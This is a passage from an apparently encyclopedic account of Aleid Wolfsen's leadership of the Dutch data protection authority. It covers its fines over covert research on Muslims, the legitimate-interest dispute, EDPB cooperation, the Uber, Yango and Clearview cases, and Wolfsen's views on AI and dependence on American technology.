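Between 2016 and 2019 the ministry of social affairs had people, organisations and networks in Muslim communities investigated without their knowledge. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) ordered the minister to destroy the data in two months (*AP instructs Minister SZW to destroy data on Muslims in two months*, 2025). The two months gave people a last chance to see what the files contained about them. According to an AP letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the research originated in a unit that the ministry had set up in response to developments in Salafism, a strict current in Islam.

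Municipalities had done similar research, and on 3 February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined ten of them. Its decision on Delft, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026), concerns a "force field analysis" of the city's Islamic community, which mapped who had influence within it. The AP found that Delft lacked a sufficient legal basis for using the data. According to MLex's *Ten Dutch municipalities fined for GDPR breaches* (2026), the ten had collected information on residents' religion and political views and cited concerns about radicalisation and terrorism. Police and security services received the studies, according to *Dutch municipalities fined for covert research on Muslim communities* (2026), an Anadolu report published by Yeni Şafak.

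The fines totalled €250,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *10 Dutch councils fined for spying on Muslim communities* (2026). Gooise Meren, one of the smaller municipalities, paid €25,000, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Municipality of Gooise Meren*. That is a modest sum for a municipality, though a larger fine would also have come out of residents' taxes. The finding that the research was illegal probably mattered more than the amount.

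### The dispute over legitimate interest

Companies objected most to Wolfsen's AP over legitimate interest, the ground in the GDPR that lets an organisation use personal data without consent. It has to pass three steps:

1. The organisation, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest.
2. The use of the data is necessary for that interest, so no less intrusive way would work as well.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

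In guidance of November 2019, the AP said that an interest passed the first step only if the law recognised it as worth protecting. A purely commercial interest, such as making more profit, did not qualify, so a company with no other motive failed before anyone considered how much harm it was doing.

This fits Wolfsen's view that using someone's data requires either a law or their consent. Legitimate interest is hard to reconcile with that view, because the company itself is the first to weigh its interest against the person's privacy.

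Two cases tested the AP's interpretation. In 2018, the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, sold its members' data to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a lottery company, which used it to approach members with offers. The AP fined the association €525,000. In 2020, the AP fined VoetbalTV €575,000 for filming amateur football matches and showing them online.

The district court annulled VoetbalTV's fine in November 2020, but by then the company was bankrupt. In July 2022 the Council of State upheld the result on narrower grounds. It found that VoetbalTV's interests were not purely commercial, because its videos also let fans watch from a distance and helped players and coaches analyse matches. The AP should therefore have gone on to the other two steps. The Council did not decide whether a purely commercial interest could ever count as legitimate.

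The Amsterdam district court put that question to the EU Court of Justice in the tennis case. In its judgment of 4 October 2024 (C-621/22), the Court held that an interest does not have to be named in law to be legitimate. A commercial interest can qualify as long as it is not itself unlawful, so the AP had been wrong on the first step.

The Court was less favourable to the tennis association on the other two steps. It said the data sharing had to be strictly necessary, and pointed out that the association could have asked its members for consent beforehand. It also doubted that members of a tennis club would expect their data to reach a company selling games of chance. It left the decision to the court in Amsterdam.

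So the AP's mistake may have made little difference to whether selling members' data was allowed. It mattered much more for VoetbalTV, because the AP had never properly weighed the company's interests against the players'.

### Too strict, or too cautious?

When Wolfsen left, Meijer and Brand, in *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA*, blamed his "ultra-strict" reading of legitimate interest for major controversies. They work for a commercial law firm, Kennedy Van der Laan, but the EU Court of Justice agreed with the critics on the first step of the legitimate interest test.

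Civil rights groups had the opposite complaint. The day before Wolfsen's successor took office, Amnesty International and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom used their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) to ask him for more enforcement. They wrote that the time for raising awareness was over, because public bodies knew the law and refused to change. They pointed to discriminatory risk profiling and to police files on peaceful protesters. They did not mention Wolfsen by name.

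The AP had scrutinised the police, and in March 2026 it sent the Tweede Kamer its findings on a police team that secretly gathers information on citizens to maintain public order (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). But Wolfsen's own evidence to the inquiry supports much of the complaint. He said the AP had "barely" fined anyone over the fight against social security fraud.

The two criticisms are compatible. The AP read the law strictly, but it investigated few of the cases that came in.

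An evaluation by Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot, covering 2018 to 2023, found a similar gap between ambition and capacity. The AP had widened its mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world. The researchers called this a "big promise" and found that the AP did not yet deliver enough to keep it. They also found that it had better control of individual work processes, and that it put more emphasis on legal enforcement and relatively less on explaining what the rules mean in practice. Many of the people they interviewed wanted clearer guidance on what the GDPR allows, and several wanted the AP to stick to its core tasks and do them very well.

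The researchers could not say whether the AP was effective, because the AP counted complaints, fines and investigations but did not measure their effect on people's privacy. This weakened Wolfsen's case for €100 million. The backlogs showed that the AP had too few staff for its workload, but nobody could show how much better doubling its budget would protect people.

The government responded in July 2025, in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). The state secretary said the evaluation did not give the insight into the AP's efficiency and effectiveness that the law requires. He and the AP agreed that the AP would develop ways to measure both, in consultation with the ministry. He also wanted the AP to separate the work it must do, such as handling complaints, from the work it chooses, and to link budget requests to the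 cost of each task. The AP and the ministry had already disagreed over who should commission the evaluation. The AP argued that its independence entitled it to do so, while the ministry considered it the minister's job.

The AP's board, which Wolfsen chaired, replied to the evaluation jointly with its advisory council. They accepted that the AP had to explain its norms and enforcement policy more clearly and promised to consult outside parties more often. The act of June 2026, published in the Staatsblad, requires the AP to consult interested parties, where appropriate, before it adopts policy rules on how to apply the GDPR or on enforcement.

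Wolfsen could not serve a third term, and Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026. According to DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP*, Potjewijd had spent 27 years at the law firm De Brauw, where his clients included TikTok and Uber, which received the AP's largest fine under Wolfsen. Monterie reports that Bits of Freedom thought this work damaged his credibility, while others thought it made him an expert. The June 2026 act also requires the minister to set qualifications for future AP members and rules for choosing them.

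## European cooperation and public positions on AI

The largest fines the AP imposed under Wolfsen concerned people who mostly lived outside the Netherlands. The AP handled those cases because the companies had their European base in the Netherlands, and it had to share its drafts with regulators in other countries. These regulators meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its members are the heads of the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part without a vote.

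The EDPB publishes guidelines on how to read the GDPR and settles disputes between national authorities. It does not investigate or fine companies itself.

### Deputy chair of the EDPB

Wolfsen sat on the EDPB because he chaired the AP. The board's members elected him deputy chair on 15 May 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Dutchman Aleid Wolfsen elected Vice-President of European Data Protection Board* (2019). He succeeded the Belgian Willem Debeuckelaere.

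Wolfsen completed a five-year mandate as Deputy Chair of the European Data Protection Board, according to the EDPB's *Zdravko Vukić elected new Deputy Chair of the European Data Protection Board*. Vukić, the head of the Croatian authority, replaced him on 19 June 2024; the year comes from the copy of the notice that the Polish authority, UODO, published under the same title (2024). Wolfsen's term was due to end on 15 May 2024, according to *New chair of the European Data Protection Board elected* from Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection, so the board chose his successor about a month late. He remained an ordinary member until he left the AP in 2026.

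The board has a chair and two deputies, who serve five-year terms and can be re-elected once. The deputies work with the chair to get the authorities to cooperate and apply the law consistently. A deputy chair has one vote like any other member and cannot give orders to another country's regulator, so the board's decisions in those years cannot be credited to Wolfsen personally. The post also did not make the AP's strict reading of legitimate interest the European standard.

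### From a local complaint to a European decision

The GDPR has a procedure, known as the one-stop shop, for companies that operate in several countries:

1. Someone complains to the authority in their own country. It passes the case to the lead supervisory authority, the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment.
2. The lead authority investigates and hears the company.
3. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, for instance those in countries where many people are affected. They have four weeks to object.
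4. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If someone does, the lead authority can revise the draft, and the others get two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the EDPB settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority.
5. The lead authority issues the decision to the company, and the authority that received the complaint informs the people who made it.

This spares companies from dealing with some thirty regulators at once, but the handling of a French driver's complaint can then depend on how many investigators the Dutch government pays for.

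### Uber and the United States

*Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), the decision in which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the taxi platform Uber €290 million, shows how long the procedure can take. On 12 June 2020, the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, and another 151 joined later. That September the organisation added a complaint about data going to the United States, which the CNIL forwarded to the AP in January 2021.

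The AP told Uber in April 2021 that it was investigating, and sent the company its report two years later. Uber replied in writing in June 2023 and at a hearing in July. The AP made its decision on 22 July 2024, more than four years after the first complaint.

The supplementary complaint came two months after the EU Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which companies could send personal data to the United States. The Court found that American law did not protect the data well enough. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the European Commission, if they ensured equivalent protection in practice.

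Uber stored its European drivers' data on American servers. The data included locations, photos, payment details and identity documents, and in some cases criminal and medical records, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber* (2024). In August 2021 Uber stopped using the standard clauses. It had no valid replacement until 21 November 2023, when it joined the Privacy Shield's successor, according to the CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024). The AP concluded that Uber had transferred data without appropriate safeguards for more than two years.

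One question was whether Uber had "transferred" any data. A driver who typed his name into the app sent it straight to the American parent company, and Uber said that its Dutch subsidiary had no part in this. The AP still counted it as a transfer. It also pointed to a second flow of data, in which the Dutch company handled drivers' requests to see their files and the American company supplied the data.

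Uber called the decision flawed and the fine "completely unjustified", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Uber to appeal Dutch DPA fine of €290m on data transfers*. The company said it had complied with the GDPR during three years of "immense uncertainty" between the EU and the United States.

There was real uncertainty about how to transfer the data legally. When the Commission issued new standard clauses in June 2021, it wrote that companies could use them only if the GDPR did not already cover what the recipient did with the data. The GDPR did cover Uber's American parent, so the clauses, which were the obvious tool, did not apply. This uncertainty is a good argument for a lower fine but a weaker argument that there was no breach, because it gave the drivers' data no more protection in America.

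Wolfsen said Uber had failed to meet the GDPR's requirements for protecting drivers' data, and the AP called the violation serious (DW, *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection*, 2024). The missing safeguards were themselves the breach, so the AP did not have to show that any American agency had read a driver's file.

The authorities in all but seven countries of the European Economic Area took part in the case and resolved it among themselves, without a binding vote by the EDPB. Uber appealed. The appeal was expected to take four years, according to Privacy International's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million*. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that it was still running in August 2026.

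### Yango and Russia

The AP's other large transfer case under Wolfsen concerned Yango, a taxi app from the Russian technology group Yandex. The company that ran the app in Finland and Norway was based in Amsterdam. The case began with alerts from the Finnish authority in 2021 and 2022. The AP opened an investigation in December 2023, and the Finnish and Norwegian authorities joined it that month.

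Wolfsen signed the decision, which is dated 1 April 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing. The AP fined the parent company, MLU B.V., €100 million and ordered it to stop the transfers immediately. The fine became public on 8 May.

Until late November 2023, all the data was on servers in Russia, and so were the keys needed to decrypt it. The company then moved the storage and the keys to Frankfurt but kept sending encrypted data to two Russian companies, arguing that these companies could not identify anyone from it. The AP disagreed, partly because for much of the period one person had been a director of both MLU and one of the Russian companies, and could foreseeably get the means to identify users.

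The AP also looked at Russian law, which requires companies like these to give the security services data and encryption keys on request. Wolfsen said that Russia had no independent privacy regulator and that its government "could potentially access this data", but he did not say that it had done so.

MLU replied that it had stored EU users' data only in the EU, in encrypted form, and that third parties had no technical means of accessing it, according to Meduza's *Yandex subsidiary fined for transferring Yango taxi users' personal data to Russia* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the AP's findings, since the breach began in May 2022, eighteen months before the move to Frankfurt. A 2023 Meduza investigation had also found the data in Russian data centres. MLU has a better case for the later period, because it said that all data had gone only through EU servers since July 2025, but the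 AP found that the breach was continuing.

The maximum fine was about €483 million, 4% of the Yandex group's turnover. Because the AP rated the breach as highly serious, the starting amount had to be between 20% and 100% of the maximum. The AP chose a figure close to the bottom of that range. MLU pledged to challenge the decision (Tar, 2026, *Taxi app Yango's EU operator vows to fight Russia data-transfer enforcement*). It had six weeks from 1 April to file an objection.

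### Clearview and facial recognition

The one-stop shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. Clearview AI, an American company, had none. It had collected billions of photos of faces from the internet, the kind of scraping Wolfsen had objected to in 2021, and turned each face into a biometric code. Its customers, mainly police forces, could upload a picture of a stranger and find other photos of the same person.

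The AP fined Clearview €30.5 million for its "illegal" database, as NL Times reported on 3 September 2024. The GDPR bans using biometric data to identify people, with narrow exceptions, and the AP found that none applied. Wolfsen called facial recognition a highly intrusive technology that nobody should simply unleash on everyone in the world.

Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. Without a lead authority, each country had to act on its own. The French, Italian and Greek regulators had already fined the company €20 million each, but the fines had not stopped it. Clearview did not file an objection to the Dutch fine, so it lost the right to appeal, but a European regulator has few ways to collect money from a company with nothing in Europe. Wolfsen said the AP would therefore examine whether it could hold the directors personally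 liable.

### Supervising algorithms

In January 2023 the AP also became the Netherlands' coordinating algorithm supervisor, a role the government created after the childcare benefits scandal. A new department gathers information on the risks of algorithms and AI, publishes regular reports on them, and brings other Dutch regulators together to agree on how to apply the rules. In July 2024 the AP warned that discriminatory algorithms were still a big problem in the Netherlands, according to NL Times.

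The role gave the AP no new power to impose fines. The AP cannot tell the financial or health regulator what to do, and it cannot ban an algorithm just because it has described that algorithm as risky in a report. But it can act under the GDPR if an algorithm uses personal data.

It did this in a third case that grew out of the French complaint against Uber. The first had ended in a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and the second in the €290 million fine. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 if it flagged them for suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The AP fined Uber almost €825 million because the GDPR generally forbids decisions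 with such serious consequences if no human is involved.

Wolfsen led the AP for most of this case but left sixteen days before the final decision, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2026) dates to 17 August 2026. Deputy chair Monique Verdier defended the decision, saying that a computer "should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are major (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It said that people now review suspensions and that drivers can contest them.

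The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three fines together, and they total about €1.125 billion. Uber may never pay most of that because its appeals against the two largest are still open.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further than the GDPR because it also covers AI systems that use no personal data. It bans some uses, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos, and sets requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2024 the AP and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government to give the AP a large role in supervision and have other regulators cover their own sectors.

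Member states had to designate their supervisors under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. The Netherlands missed the deadline, and by the end of that year the government had still not sent parliament the necessary bill. Despite its coordinating role, the AP cannot impose fines under the act without such a law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk AI systems and making it easier for developers to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. NL Times reported that the AP warned of risks in the proposals.

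### What Wolfsen himself said about AI

Wolfsen made his most detailed statements on risk profiling in October 2023, when he testified to the parliamentary inquiry. He treated the tax administration's use of nationality in its risk model as ordinary discrimination rather than a new technical problem.

By the summer of 2026 Wolfsen was also warning about chatbots. On 6 July the Reformatorisch Dagblad, a Protestant daily, published an interview with him under his remark that people throw their whole lives into chatbots and never get them back. He also said that Europe had the best protection of fundamental rights in the world. Drimble's *Vertrekkend AP-baas Aleid Wolfsen* (2026) shows that the interview, which circulated on news sites that month, came from the newspaper.

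"Never" overstates the legal position, since the GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their data. But it is a fair practical warning, because removing what a model has learned from a conversation is much harder than deleting the stored conversation.

On 19 June 2026, Wolfsen criticised dependence on American technology, telling the radio presenter Sven Kockelmann that half the Dutch government would come to a standstill the next day if the American president wanted it. According to NPO Radio 1's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, he was responding to Donald Trump's request that the American company Anthropic block foreign access to its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for reasons of national security. Wolfsen found it striking that the company had obeyed even though, he said, Trump had used no legal power.

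*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) differs from Wolfsen on the legal power and reports that the US government used export controls.

Wolfsen's other example was the judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who he said had lost access to Gmail and could no longer make payments because Trump disliked their rulings. In their case, the United States had imposed sanctions, so companies that cut the judges off were complying with the law. This makes his warning more serious, because a Dutch ministry cannot protect itself by finding an American supplier more willing to resist the president.

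"Half the government" was a figure of speech, and Wolfsen gave no count of the systems at risk. The only data he wanted to take away from American companies was sensitive material such as health records, banking systems and people's dealings with the government. He said that public bodies should have exit strategies so that they could quickly move their data or switch to an alternative, and that many had none. He praised Amsterdam and Copenhagen for reducing their dependence. He also welcomed the government's decision to block the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which runs infrastructure for DigiD, the login for Dutch public services. He wanted European governments to develop their own AI systems and data storage as soon as possible.

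Here he feared that Americans could cut off the services on which the Dutch state runs, whereas the Uber case was about whether drivers' data was safe in America.

The AI risks Wolfsen stressed were discrimination, loss of privacy and foreign power over essential systems. NPO Radio 1's account of the interview includes nothing about people losing control of advanced AI, although the conversation began with Anthropic's two most advanced models. The interview was about Europe's dependence, so this omission doesn't show that he dismissed the danger. The "kill switch" he talked about was one that Trump might use against the Netherlands, not one for shutting down a dangerous AI.
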